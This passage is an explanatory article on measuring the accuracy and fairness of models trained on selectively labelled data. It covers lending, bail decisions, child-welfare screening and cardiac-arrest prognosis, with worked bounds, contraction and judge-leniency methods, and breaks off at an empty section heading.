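# What accuracy means for models trained on filtered outcomes

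## What accuracy means when only some outcomes are seen

Data has selective labels when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. Consumer lending is the usual example. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, so a model trained on the lender's files to predict default learns only from approved borrowers. Its accuracy is also measured only on approved borrowers, although the lender then uses it to score everyone who applies.

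Courts likewise can't see what defendants they kept in jail would have done if released, and hospitals can't see what a test would have shown in patients nobody tested. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name, starting from the observation that cases with visible outcomes are not a random sample of the population. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes running into the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the model advised against a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed whether the model was right. When the model favored a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check, although these are the cases that matter to a company hoping to lend to more people.

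Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe the problem with four variables. X is the recorded features of an applicant, such as income and credit history. Y* is the true outcome, here 1 if the applicant would default on the loan and 0 if the applicant would repay. Z is 1 when the lender sees that outcome and 0 when it does not. The dataset records Y = Z × Y*, so Y is 0 both for a borrower who repaid and for an applicant who never got a loan. Without the Z column, an analyst would count every refused applicant as having repaid.

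Accuracy is the share of predictions that come out right, and with these letters it can refer to three different quantities:

- Accuracy on labelled cases is the share of right predictions among people with Z = 1. Any lender can compute it.
- Population accuracy is the share of right predictions, judged against Y*, among everyone the model scores. This is what most people take an accuracy figure to mean, and the file does not contain it.
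- Accuracy on filled-in labels is what a lender gets by guessing each missing outcome and then scoring the model against the completed file.

If a lender funds 600 of 1,000 applicants and a model correctly predicts the outcome for 540 of those 600, its accuracy on labelled cases is 90%. If the lender fills in the 400 missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, all 400 count as correct and accuracy rises to 94%, even though no new outcomes have been observed. If the lender instead assumes that all 400 would have defaulted, and the model predicts default for 300 of them, accuracy is 84%. Credit scorers call methods for filling in these outcomes reject inference, and whichever method they use, part of the resulting accuracy figure measures agreement with guessed outcomes.

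The distinction has some legal relevance. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and Liu and colleagues warn that figures computed only from observed outcomes may misrepresent true performance.

Even when an outcome is seen, it may be recorded wrongly. If a bank writes off late accounts sooner in one district than in another, for example, part of the difference in their recorded default rates will come from bookkeeping. Systematic errors of this kind are called label bias. The STANDING Together recommendations on health data, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, list typical sources, including experts' subjective judgement and proxy measures, such as using the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needs. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label bias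 fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data, because a gap between groups could come from biased labels or from a real difference.

The decision may also have changed the outcome. A borrower who would repay comfortably at 8% interest may default at 25%, so a default recorded on the 25% loan would be the wrong outcome for a loan at 8%. Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes, writing Y(d) for what would happen to a person under decision d. In D'Amour's lending example, the outcome of interest is what would happen if the lender granted the loan, and the notation assumes that this depends only on the decision, not on who or what made it. The calculations below deal only with unseen outcomes, and treat recorded outcomes as correct and loan terms as fixed.

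### When labelled cases can stand in for the rest

How much the labelled cases mislead depends on why the other labels are missing. Outcomes are missing completely at random when the chance of seeing one does not depend on the features or the outcome, as if the lender funded loans by tossing a coin. They are missing at random when, among people with the same recorded features, the chance of seeing the outcome does not depend on what it is. Despite the name, the lender may still be choosing deliberately on those features. Outcomes are missing not at random when the chance of seeing one depends on the outcome even among people with the same recorded features.

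Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen simulated all three in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022). They generated 10,000 cases with two features each, gave the model the exact formula that produced the outcomes, and then hid labels in different ways. Besides accuracy, they tracked recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags; precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive; and AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

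| Whose outcomes are visible | Accuracy | Recall | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Half of them, by coin toss | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Mostly cases that are hard to predict | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mostly cases that are easy to predict | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| All negatives, half the positives | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| All positives, half the negatives | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

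Every row uses the same model. In the rows for hard and easy cases, the labels are missing at random, yet measured accuracy is still 12 points too low or 10 points too high. In the last two rows, the labels are missing not at random. Accuracy appears unaffected there, but Corbin and colleagues point out that this is only because the model happens to be equally good on positives and negatives. Its predicted probabilities, which are exactly right, appear too high in one of these rows and too low in the other.

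Testing a model only on selected cases can make its measured accuracy too low or too high. Cook (2017), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated a classifier with an AUC of 0.830 on a random sample. When he tested it only on the half of the cases that it had scored highest, the AUC fell to 0.719, because those cases had fairly similar scores. When he instead selected the test cases using a highly predictive, unrelated classifier, the AUC rose to 0.936. A lender that knows its labels are selective therefore can't correct the measured AUC simply by subtracting a few points.

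If outcomes are missing at random, reweighting the labelled cases corrects the accuracy estimate. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 applicants have long credit histories and 500 have short ones, and that the lender funded 450 of the long and 150 of the short. The model is right on 432 of the 450 (96%) and 108 of the 150 (72%), or 540 of 600 overall, the same 90% as before. But people with short histories are half of the applicants and only a quarter of the labels. To correct for this, we weight each funded applicant by the inverse of the chance of being funded, which is 500/450 = 1.11 for long histories and 500/150 = 3.33 for short ones. The weighted number of right predictions is then 480 + 360 = 840 out of 1,000, so the estimated population accuracy is 84%. In general, each labelled case gets the weight 1/π(X), where π(X) is the chance that a person with features X has a visible outcome.

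The repair also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome seen. If the lender had funded nobody with a short history, there would be no such cases to weight up. Missingness at random and overlap are hard to satisfy together in practice. A lender that approves by a fixed cutoff on a computed score uses only X, so the missing outcomes are missing at random, but π(X) is zero below the cutoff. Loan officers with discretion may approve some of every kind of applicant, but they probably do so using what Liu and colleagues call "soft information", such as an interview or a document that never reached the database. If that information helps to predict default, labels are missing not at random. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections often fail on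 selective labels even without such hidden information.

Applicants' choices also affect which outcomes are seen. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) note in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that a loan exists only if the applicant accepts the offer, which may depend on what a rival bank offered. Ulichney and Coston (2026) explain in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that observed data can be used to partly test overlap, but not to directly test the assumption that selection depends only on recorded features.

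In the simulation by Corbin and colleagues, the weighted estimates recovered the true figures everywhere, including where labels were missing not at random, but the researchers had set the chance of seeing each label themselves. A lender would have to estimate how that chance depends on default without seeing whether the applicants it rejected would have defaulted. Their more practical suggestion is to make some of the selection random on purpose. They simulated a hospital deployment in which a model advises doctors to skip blood tests with predictable results. The easy cases disappeared from the record, and the measured AUC dropped by up to 20% while the model was working as intended. Withholding a small random share of the alerts brought back enough of those cases for reweighting to give the right AUC, although the estimates grew noisier as the share shrank and the weights grew.

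### The range without assumptions

Without any assumption about the missing outcomes, arithmetic still gives limits. Write p for the share of applicants with a label, a for accuracy on them, and u for the unknown accuracy on everyone else. Then

population accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × u.

With 60% of applicants labelled and the model right on 90% of them, population accuracy is 0.54 + 0.4u, where u is the model's accuracy on the unlabelled 40%. Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, population accuracy can be anything from 54% to 94%, and every value in that range is consistent with the lender's data. Reweighting gives 84% because it assumes that refused applicants behave like funded ones with the same length of credit history, which puts u at 75%.

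These are worst-case bounds. Cochran used the idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, then dropped it as too conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski later built a research programme on it. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) derives the same kind of range for average customer ratings and shows that its width is proportional to the share of ratings missing. For accuracy, the width equals the missing share, which is 40 points here.

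Cochran's complaint has some merit. Accuracy would be as low as 54% only if the model were wrong about all 400 refused applicants, and few people would believe that of a model that is right about 90% of the others. A lender willing to assume that the model is right about at least half of the refused applicants can raise the lower bound to 74%. But the bounds at least make clear that the extra 20 points come from an assumption.

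The range can also be narrower if the lender only wants to know whether the model would decide better than its officers. The 300 applicants whom both would refuse don't affect that comparison, because the model and the officers are either both right or both wrong about each of them. The only unknown outcomes that matter are those of the 100 applicants whom the officers refused and the model would approve. Under D'Amour's formula, with both kinds of mistake counted equally, the range for the difference in accuracy is 20 points wide.

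Rambachan and colleagues' method falls between the two extremes. The analyst states how much more often unfunded applicants might default than funded ones with the same features, and the method computes the resulting range of accuracy. They applied it to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of them funded. If unfunded applicants default as often as funded ones with the same features, a benchmark credit score has an AUC of 0.637. If unfunded applicants may be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC lies between 0.575 and 0.705, so the score might be only a little better than chance or fairly useful. The factor of 1.5 has to come from knowledge of the business because the repayment data don't contain it.

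### Comparing groups

Questions of fairness add a second unknown, because they compare two such figures. How much that hurts depends on the measure. Statistical parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. Checking it takes the model's decisions and the applicants' group membership, and no outcomes at all, so missing labels do no harm. Equal error rates, also known as equalized odds, require the model to make each kind of mistake equally often in each group: the same recall, and the same share of good borrowers wrongly flagged. Both are shares of people with a given Y*, and some of those people are among the refused. Even the number to divide by is unknown. (That statistical parity is easier to measure is of course no argument that it is the fairer standard.)

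Missing labels make a gap in plain accuracy just as uncertain. Suppose 80% of applicants in one group are labelled and 40% in another, and the model is right on 90% of the labelled cases in each, so the measured gap is zero. Depending on how many unlabelled cases the model gets right, its accuracy across all applicants could be anywhere from 72% to 92% in the first group and from 36% to 96% in the second. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 56 points in favour of the first group to 24 points in favour of the second, so we don't know which group the model is more accurate for.

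The ranges don't distinguish between these possibilities, but a more worrying one is that the model does somewhat worse on unseen cases, and equally so in both groups. If it is right on 70% of them, population accuracy is 86% in the group with more labels and 78% in the group with fewer. The whole 8-point gap comes from how often the lender approved applicants from each group in the past, and accuracy on labelled cases doesn't reveal it.

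Accuracy gaps in real data vary in how sensitive they are to assumptions about unseen outcomes. In the Australian data, Rambachan and colleagues found that the credit score's mean square error, the average squared distance between predicted risk and outcome, was 24% larger for funded applicants below the median income than for those above it. That gap remains unless unfunded applicants are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as comparable funded ones. The two income groups had similar AUCs (0.616 below the median and 0.603 above it), and a factor of 1.25 was enough to make their ranges of possible AUCs overlap almost entirely.

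### Why more applicants do not help

Collecting more cases under the same approval policy does not narrow this range. An accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points with 600 labelled cases and about 0.04 with 600,000. But a lender with 600,000 labelled cases under that policy also has 400,000 refused applicants. The share missing is still 40%, and the range still runs from 54% to 94%, though its endpoints are estimated more precisely. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which comes from a limited sample, from identification problems, which persist however large the sample grows and are often the dominant difficulty. Missing outcomes are an identification problem, and according to Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, such problems improve only with different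 and better data, such as data with fewer missing outcomes.

The most direct way to get such data is to approve some applicants whom the lender would normally refuse. Otherwise, an outside measurement can help. If a refused applicant has a credit card elsewhere, whether they default on it is evidence about whether they would have defaulted on the loan. Where cases are assigned to decision makers at random, as in some courts, the lenient ones make it possible to see outcomes that would otherwise be missing. Chen and colleagues had a language model read customer-service conversations and estimate each customer's satisfaction, including for those who left no rating. In partly simulated experiments on real conversations, using these estimates made the ranges for average satisfaction about 89% narrower. The estimates did not have to be accurate, only unrelated to whether a customer left a rating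 once the customer's true satisfaction and recorded features were held fixed.

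## Bail decisions and the defendants who were not released

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge bases this decision largely on a prediction of whether the defendant would return to court and avoid committing crimes if released. Judges make millions of these decisions a year, and researchers have often used the records to test whether an algorithm predicts better than judges do. But as with refused loans, the records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

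Judges also see things that the records omit. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records. Fifty come to the hearing with family, and 10% of them would miss their court date. The other fifty come alone, and 40% of them would miss it. If the judge releases only the first fifty, an algorithm trained on their outcomes will give all 100 defendants a risk of 10%, although the true average is 25%. It may well recommend releasing the fifty the judge had reason to worry about. The outcomes of those fifty are missing not at random, and reweighting by recorded features can't fix the problem because both groups have the same recorded features.

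### Contraction

Judges who handle similar cases often release very different shares of them. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which uses these differences to compare an algorithm with judges without guessing any outcomes. It has four steps:

1. Take the full caseload of the most lenient judge and set aside the defendants whom that judge jailed.
2. Rank the released defendants by the algorithm's predicted risk.
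3. Remove the riskiest from the list until the share of the caseload still released matches the release rate of a stricter judge.
4. Count the recorded failures among those who remain, and compare the result with the stricter judge's failure rate.

Suppose that judges A and B each see 1,000 similar defendants. Judge A jails 100 and judge B jails 200. To match B's total, the algorithm jails 100 more people, choosing those with the highest predicted risk among the 900 whom A released. Court records show that 50 of those 100 failed to appear.

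| | Jailed | Released | Failed to appear | Failures as a share of the caseload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100 | 900 | 135 | 13.5% |
| Judge B | 200 | 800 | 104 | 10.4% |
| Judge A's caseload after the algorithm jails 100 more | 200 | 800 | 85 | 8.5% |

The figure of 85 is a count of recorded outcomes, because Judge A released all 100 of the people whom the algorithm would jail and the court knows what each of them did. The release rates have to match because any judge can lower the failure rate by jailing more people. Both rates are 80% here, so the comparison depends only on which people are jailed.

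Contraction requires judges with comparable caseloads. If judge A sat in a court that handled mostly minor offences, the gap between 85 and 104 failures might have nothing to do with the algorithm. Randomly assigning cases makes caseloads comparable, at least among judges who work in the same court at the same time. The method also requires lenient judges with many cases. It only works for release rates no higher than the most lenient judge's, so we can't use judge A's files to estimate what would happen if a court released 95% of defendants. If judge A had seen only 50 people, the estimate would be very noisy.

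The 8.5% is the failure rate when judge A jails 100 people and the algorithm then jails 100 more. The algorithm's rate on its own could be different, because it might have released some of the people A jailed. Suppose it would jail 70 of those 100, along with 130 of the people A released, and that 62 of the 130 failed to appear. That leaves 73 recorded failures, plus 0 to 30 possible failures among the 30 people A jailed and the algorithm would release. The algorithm's own failure rate is therefore between 7.3% and 10.3%. Even the worst case here is slightly better than judge B, but it wouldn't be if the algorithm and judge A agreed less often. Rambachan and colleagues point out that, in general, contraction picks a single value from the range that the data allow.

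Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. They also ran simulations in which they knew every outcome, and contraction's estimates were closer to the true failure rates than those from scoring only the labelled cases or filling in the missing outcomes.

### The New York study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law required judges to weigh. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear, a finding that doesn't depend on the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

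The best-known estimates come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. With the same number of people in jail, crime (here mainly failure to appear in court) would fall by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, courts could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

These figures need more assumptions than contraction does. An algorithm that decides every case will release some people whom judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate outcomes for them from released defendants with similar records. In the example of the 100 defendants with identical records, this method would assign a 10% risk to jailed defendants who would fail 40% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the evaluation assuming that jailed defendants would fail more often than comparable released ones. They also grouped judges by leniency and used contraction, and the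 algorithm again did better than the stricter judges. I'd put more weight on that result than on the exact figure of 24.7%.

Another objection is that judges may not be trying to minimize missed court dates. A judge might jail someone who is certain to return to court because the charge is violent and the alleged victim lives next door. An evaluation based on failures to appear would count that decision as a mistake. Other judges may care about racial disparities, or about a defendant who would lose a job or custody of a child. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the aims they could measure. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. These results answer much of the objection, but they can't address aims that the data don't record.

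The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) later asked a narrower question about New York, whether judges make systematic prediction mistakes. By its definition, a judge makes such a mistake only if release decisions reflect wrong estimates of how often groups of defendants fail to appear, rather than the judge's own preferences about which cases call for bail. Researchers don't know those preferences, but they can partly get around this by comparing groups of defendants who differ only in ways that shouldn't matter to the judge's aims. If a judge jails the lower-risk group and releases the higher-risk one, a mistaken prediction becomes the more plausible explanation. This method still requires someone to decide which differences shouldn't matter.

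### Judges as an instrument

Economists call the random assignment of judges an instrument, meaning something that shifts a decision but is not otherwise connected to the outcome. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to studies of this kind, gives two main conditions. Courts must assign the decision makers at random, and the assignment must affect outcomes only through the decision itself. The second condition could fail in a bail court. If one judge releases people with reminders and supervision and another releases them with neither, the same defendant might appear in court if released by the first judge but not if released by the second.

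*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) works out what can be learned from an instrument about a model's error rate across everyone, labelled or not. Each judge's caseload gives a range for the share of all defendants who would fail to appear if released. For judge A, the range runs from 13.5%, if none of the 100 jailed defendants would have failed to appear, to 23.5%, if all of them would have. For judge B, it runs from 10.4% to 30.4%. If the caseloads are comparable, the true share must lie in both ranges, between the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. That gives 13.5% to 23.5%, so judge B's caseload doesn't narrow the range from judge A's.

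A third judge with different habits can narrow the range further. Suppose judge C releases 850 of 1,000 similar defendants and 160 of them fail. C's range is 16% to 31%, so the combined range narrows to 16% to 23.5%. C released fewer people than A and still saw more failures, which suggests that C is a worse judge of risk. But C's mistakes are useful here because they reveal outcomes for the kinds of defendants A jailed. If every stricter judge jailed everyone A would jail, plus some others, the most lenient judge's range would be the best available.

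The same arithmetic gives limits for accuracy. A crude model that predicts everyone will appear is correct for 85% of the people A released and 87% of the people B released. Its accuracy across all defendants is between 76.5% and 84%, so both figures for labelled cases are too high. Chen, Li and Mao calculate such ranges for each combination of recorded features and train a classifier to keep its worst possible error low.

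They also give a formula for an exact answer, which with two judges divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases. Judge A released 10 percentage points more of the caseload than judge B and saw 3.1 points more failures, so the formula gives 3.1/10 = 31%. But the overall failure rate can't be above 23.5%, which is what it would be if everyone A jailed had failed. The formula goes wrong because it treats the defendants the judges disagree about as typical of everyone. Here those defendants are much riskier than average, as we'd expect if judges release the safest people first.

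Random assignment is therefore not enough to calculate an exact error rate. Chen, Li and Mao show that the formula holds only if, among people with the same record, hidden risk is unrelated to how much the chance of release varies from judge to judge. This is true, for example, if the records contain everything that helps predict the outcome, or if all judges respond to hidden information in the same way and differ only by a fixed amount of leniency. The researchers consider these conditions too strong for many applications.

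Reading the 31% more modestly, as the failure rate of the extra people whom A released, still assumes that A releases everyone B would release. This kind of assumption fails when judges differ in skill. Judge C, who is stricter than A overall, must have released some people whom A would have jailed. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) loosens the assumption so that judges with different observed characteristics may also differ in skill, and shows that the data can still identify some meaningful effects. Contraction avoids this problem because it only counts outcomes in one judge's caseload.

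To test their classifiers, Chen, Li and Mao used 10,459 home loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They invented ten loan officers, assigned each application to one at random, and made the officers' decisions depend partly on a hidden variable related to repayment. They then hid the outcomes of the refused loans, trained several kinds of model on the rest, and measured accuracy on test cases with every outcome visible. Reweighting by recorded features did about as well as making no correction. The classifiers that used differences between the officers did better, and their advantage grew as the hidden variable mattered more. The method based on ranges beat the one based on the exact formula, even when the data satisfied the formula's assumption. Chen, Li and Mao suggest that the formula did worse because it divides one estimate by another, which makes it unstable.

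However, a real lender had approved all 10,459 applications, so the experiment's ground truth excludes applicants the lender actually refused.

### Limits based on outside knowledge

If judges all have similar habits, or a court doesn't assign them at random, limits have to come from somewhere else. The method of Rambachan and colleagues works from the gap between jailed and released defendants with the same records. For any given record,

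overall failure rate = failure rate of those released + share jailed × gap.

The analyst sets limits on the gap between the failure rates of jailed and released defendants. Judge A jailed 10% of the caseload, and 15% of the defendants A released failed. If we assume that all of A's defendants have similar records, and that those jailed would fail at least as often as those released and at most twice as often, the gap is between 0 and 15 points. The overall failure rate if everyone were released would then be between 15% and 16.5%, a range 1.5 points wide, compared with 10 points without these assumptions.

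That may be too narrow. Judge C's caseload contained at least 160 people who would fail, so a comparable caseload like A's should contain about as many. A released only 135 of them, which leaves at least 25 among the 100 whom A jailed. A's jailed defendants would therefore fail at least 1.67 times as often as the released ones, so Judge C's data would have shown an analyst that an assumed factor of 1.5 was too low. An instrument is one of several ways to set limits on the gap in the framework of Rambachan and colleagues, alongside a plain multiplier.

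Another way is to use a substitute outcome, such as the credit card defaults mentioned earlier. This assumes that the substitute matches the true outcome equally often for funded and refused applicants with the same features. Suppose it matches for 90% of funded applicants, and 20% of refused applicants defaulted on their cards. Then between 10% and 30% of the refused applicants would have defaulted on the loan.

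Rambachan and colleagues put their limits on outcomes because they think limits on how people made past decisions are harder to reason about. For example, a lender may understand its own approval rules quite well but know little about why some applicants turned down its offers.

Sometimes the overall rate is known from another source. Garg, Balachandar and Pierson use such a rate for medical tests, where doctors decide whom to test but other sources may show how common the disease is. They also assume that doctors' testing decisions reflect some expertise. In the bail example, an overall failure rate of 20% would mean 200 failures in A's caseload, 65 of them among the 100 people in jail, but it wouldn't show which of the 100 they were.

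### Experts as the source of the missing outcome

All the comparisons between judges depend on disagreement. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there is no lenient judge to learn from. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using this agreement to fill in the missing outcomes. They first train a model to predict the human decision. Where the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome, such as release, is below 5%, they record the outcome the experts evidently expected as if it had happened. Every kind of case then has some labels, so they can reweight the remaining labelled cases.

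They tested this on a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives more than 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The model predicts whether the authorities will place the child outside the home within two years, which the data show only for investigated reports. They had 83,311 reports about 47,305 children and used the first report for each child. Adding the experts' expected outcomes made almost no difference to measured performance, because the call workers rarely agreed strongly enough to dismiss a whole kind of report.

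De-Arteaga and colleagues then altered the data so that workers dismissed many more reports, and were always right to do so. The model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the dismissed reports, which showed only when the test set included them. The experiment shows how large an error could be missed by testing on labelled cases alone. It can't show whether experts who agree are usually right, because the researchers altered the data to make them right.

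Experts can agree for reasons other than being correct. In one of the paper's examples, people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release. Every judge will jail such a defendant, but they may be following a legal rule rather than predicting that the person would flee. Recording the defendant as a failure would treat the rule as evidence of how the defendant would behave. Experts may also share a prejudice, a problem De-Arteaga and colleagues leave to later work. They suggest that comparing the model's ratings with the experts' judgments is still a useful check when it's unclear whether agreement means correctness. If the model rates a case as high-risk and nearly every call worker would dismiss it, at least one side is wrong and someone should find out which.

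A study of cardiac arrest used expert judgement on a much larger share of cases. Many patients remain in a coma after their heart has been restarted, and doctors who see little hope of recovery may withdraw life support. These patients then die, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. Counting their deaths as failures to recover makes the problem worse, because a model trained that way largely learns to predict when doctors withdraw treatment. If doctors then rely on the model, its pessimistic predictions can lead them to withdraw life support, and the resulting deaths seem to confirm the predictions.

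In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 2,497 such patients at one American medical center. They treated the outcome as known for 1,068 patients, of whom 726 recovered consciousness and survived to leave the hospital. The outcome was hidden for the other 1,429, because doctors withdrew life support (867 cases) or because of organ failure or another arrest (562 cases). Three to five experts had read a summary of each hidden case and chosen one of seven ranges for the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Most of their answers were 1% or lower. Shen and colleagues turned each range into a number, usually its upper end, and averaged the numbers for each patient.

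They then trained neural networks, varying the weight given to the experts' estimates and to the known cases with poor outcomes. The table shows three of these networks. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from the experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
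| Moderate weight on the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models are equally good by AUC, but AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. A doctor deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know whether the chance of recovery is 1% or 40%, and the models differ enormously in the chances they give. Agreement with the experts also lowers accuracy on the patients with known outcomes. Since 68% of those patients recovered, forecasting 68% for all of them would give a Brier score of 0.218. The moderate model is slightly worse than that, and the strong model is much worse because it gives low chances even to patients who did recover.

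These data can't show whether the model trained on known outcomes is too optimistic about the hidden patients or the experts are too pessimistic. Two-thirds of the hidden patients were in the most severe category of coma. Among patients in that category whose outcome is known, about 63 of 299 (21%) recovered, which is far above the experts' typical estimate. But doctors presumably continued treatment for the patients who looked most promising, so 21% is probably too high for those whose outcome is hidden. The experts' knowledge has a similar gap, because they trained in hospitals where doctors often withdraw treatment from such patients. They have probably seen few of them treated for long enough to learn whether they would recover.

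Shen and colleagues call the estimates evidence of what experts believe, and report the results for known and hidden cases separately. I think this is right, because a single accuracy figure for all 2,497 patients would combine how well the model predicts what happened in the known cases with how well it agrees with the experts on the hidden ones.

Averaging the experts' ratings hides their disagreement. Some patients had ratings both above and below 1%, a threshold that matters in decisions about life support. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) raises the same problem for predictions of court judgments. It treats rulings by seven-judge chambers as uncertain, because a higher chamber might have decided differently, and one of the methods it tests uses the share of the seven judges who found a violation as the label. The paper warns that the "average expert" this creates may not be valid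 in practice.

Agreement with experts is a poor test of whether a model can improve on them, though it may be good enough if the aim is to reproduce their judgement more cheaply. Suppose a court filled in its missing outcomes by assuming that all 100 people judge A jailed would have failed to appear. Every one of judge A's decisions to jail would then count as correct. The algorithm would have released 30 of those people, and each would count as a failure. Its failure rate would be 10.3%, the top of its possible range, even if all 30 would have come back to court.

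## The fairness trade-off in simulated data where the truth is known

Scoring a model against wrong records raises its score when it repeats their errors. This problem is most serious in debates about fairness. People often propose a fairer model because they suspect past decisions were discriminatory, and then use the records of those decisions to estimate how much accuracy the fairer model would lose.

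The usual claim is that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) collects examples of this claim from Google, banking, academia and DARPA, the US defence research agency, whose 2023 call for proposals referred to "well-studied trade-offs between accuracy and fairness". The basic argument is that a fairness rule excludes some models, and the best of those that remain can't be more accurate than the best of them all.

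Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, call the trade-off "inherent" and show how to estimate its size. A model given each applicant's true probability of being qualified makes the fewest mistakes by selecting everyone whose probability is at least 50%. Raising this cutoff for one group and lowering it for another makes their selection rates more equal with the fewest extra mistakes. Suppose the lower cutoff is 40%. The model then selects people with a 45% chance of being qualified and is wrong about 55% of them, whereas rejecting them would be wrong for only 45%. Adding up these extra mistakes gives the smallest possible loss of accuracy for each degree of fairness.

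The calculation is correct for whatever labels it uses. In practice, these are usually the recorded labels, so "qualified" means "recorded as qualified". *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) describes this kind of accuracy as label alignment, the share of predictions that match the known labels.

### A cost that is really a gain

Suppose an employer has two groups of 500 applicants, and half of each group is qualified. Past assessors recognized all 250 qualified people in the first group, but recorded 100 of the 250 in the second as unqualified. One model copies the records exactly, and another is always right about who is qualified.

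| | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth | Selected from first group | Selected from second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the records | 100% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Perfect model | 90% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Replacing the first model with the second closes a 20-point gap in selection rates and raises true accuracy by ten points, although accuracy measured against the records falls by ten points.

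Equal selection rates don't guarantee this gain. Suppose the employer starts with the copying model's choices and selects another 100 people from the second group. If they are the 100 whom the assessors marked down, every decision is right. If they are all truly unqualified, accuracy falls to 80%, because the employer has wrongly selected 100 people and still missed 100 qualified ones. If the employer picks them at random from the 350 recorded as unqualified, accuracy is about 86%. The employer could also equalize the rates by selecting only 150 people from each group, which gives 80% accuracy. All four policies score 90% against the records, so the records can't show which is best.

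Fairness measures that rely on biased labels are also misleading. Judged by the records, the copying model satisfies equalized odds because it makes no mistakes in either group. The perfect model appears to select 29% of the unqualified people in the second group (100 of 350) and none in the first, so an auditor would call it unfair. But the copying model actually finds all of the qualified people in the first group and only 60% of those in the second. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, prove a similar result for calibration, which requires that 30% of the people given a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome in each group. Enforcing equal calibration on biased labels necessarily leaves predictions for the groups miscalibrated against the true labels.

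Statistical parity escapes this particular problem because it depends only on whom the model selects.

### When the cost is real

Now suppose that the labels are correct, and that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second are qualified. A perfect model selects 300 people from the first group and 200 from the second. To select 250 from each, the employer must reject 50 qualified people and accept 50 unqualified ones. That is 100 mistakes among 1,000 applicants, so equal selection really does lower accuracy, from 100% to 90%.

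The records may look the same whether or not they are accurate. In the first example, they show that 50% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified. If those rates were true, selecting 40% of each group would lower accuracy by ten percentage points. An analyst who has only the records can't tell whether equal selection would correct 100 mistakes or add 100.

An employer may still have good reasons to accept a real loss of accuracy. Cooper and Abrams give the example of affirmative action, which treats applicants unequally to repair the effects of past discrimination. But that argument is about what the employer owes people, and doesn't depend on the records being wrong.

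Cofone goes further and argues that there can be no trade-off with fairness measures based on error rates, such as equalized odds, because these measures already include accuracy. But the absence of a trade-off is guaranteed only for a model that makes no mistakes. If a model is worse at identifying qualified people in one group than in another, equalizing the error rates may increase its total mistakes. Sharma and colleagues calculate such a loss of accuracy for equal opportunity, the weaker requirement that recall be the same in each group.

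### Testing the claim with known labels

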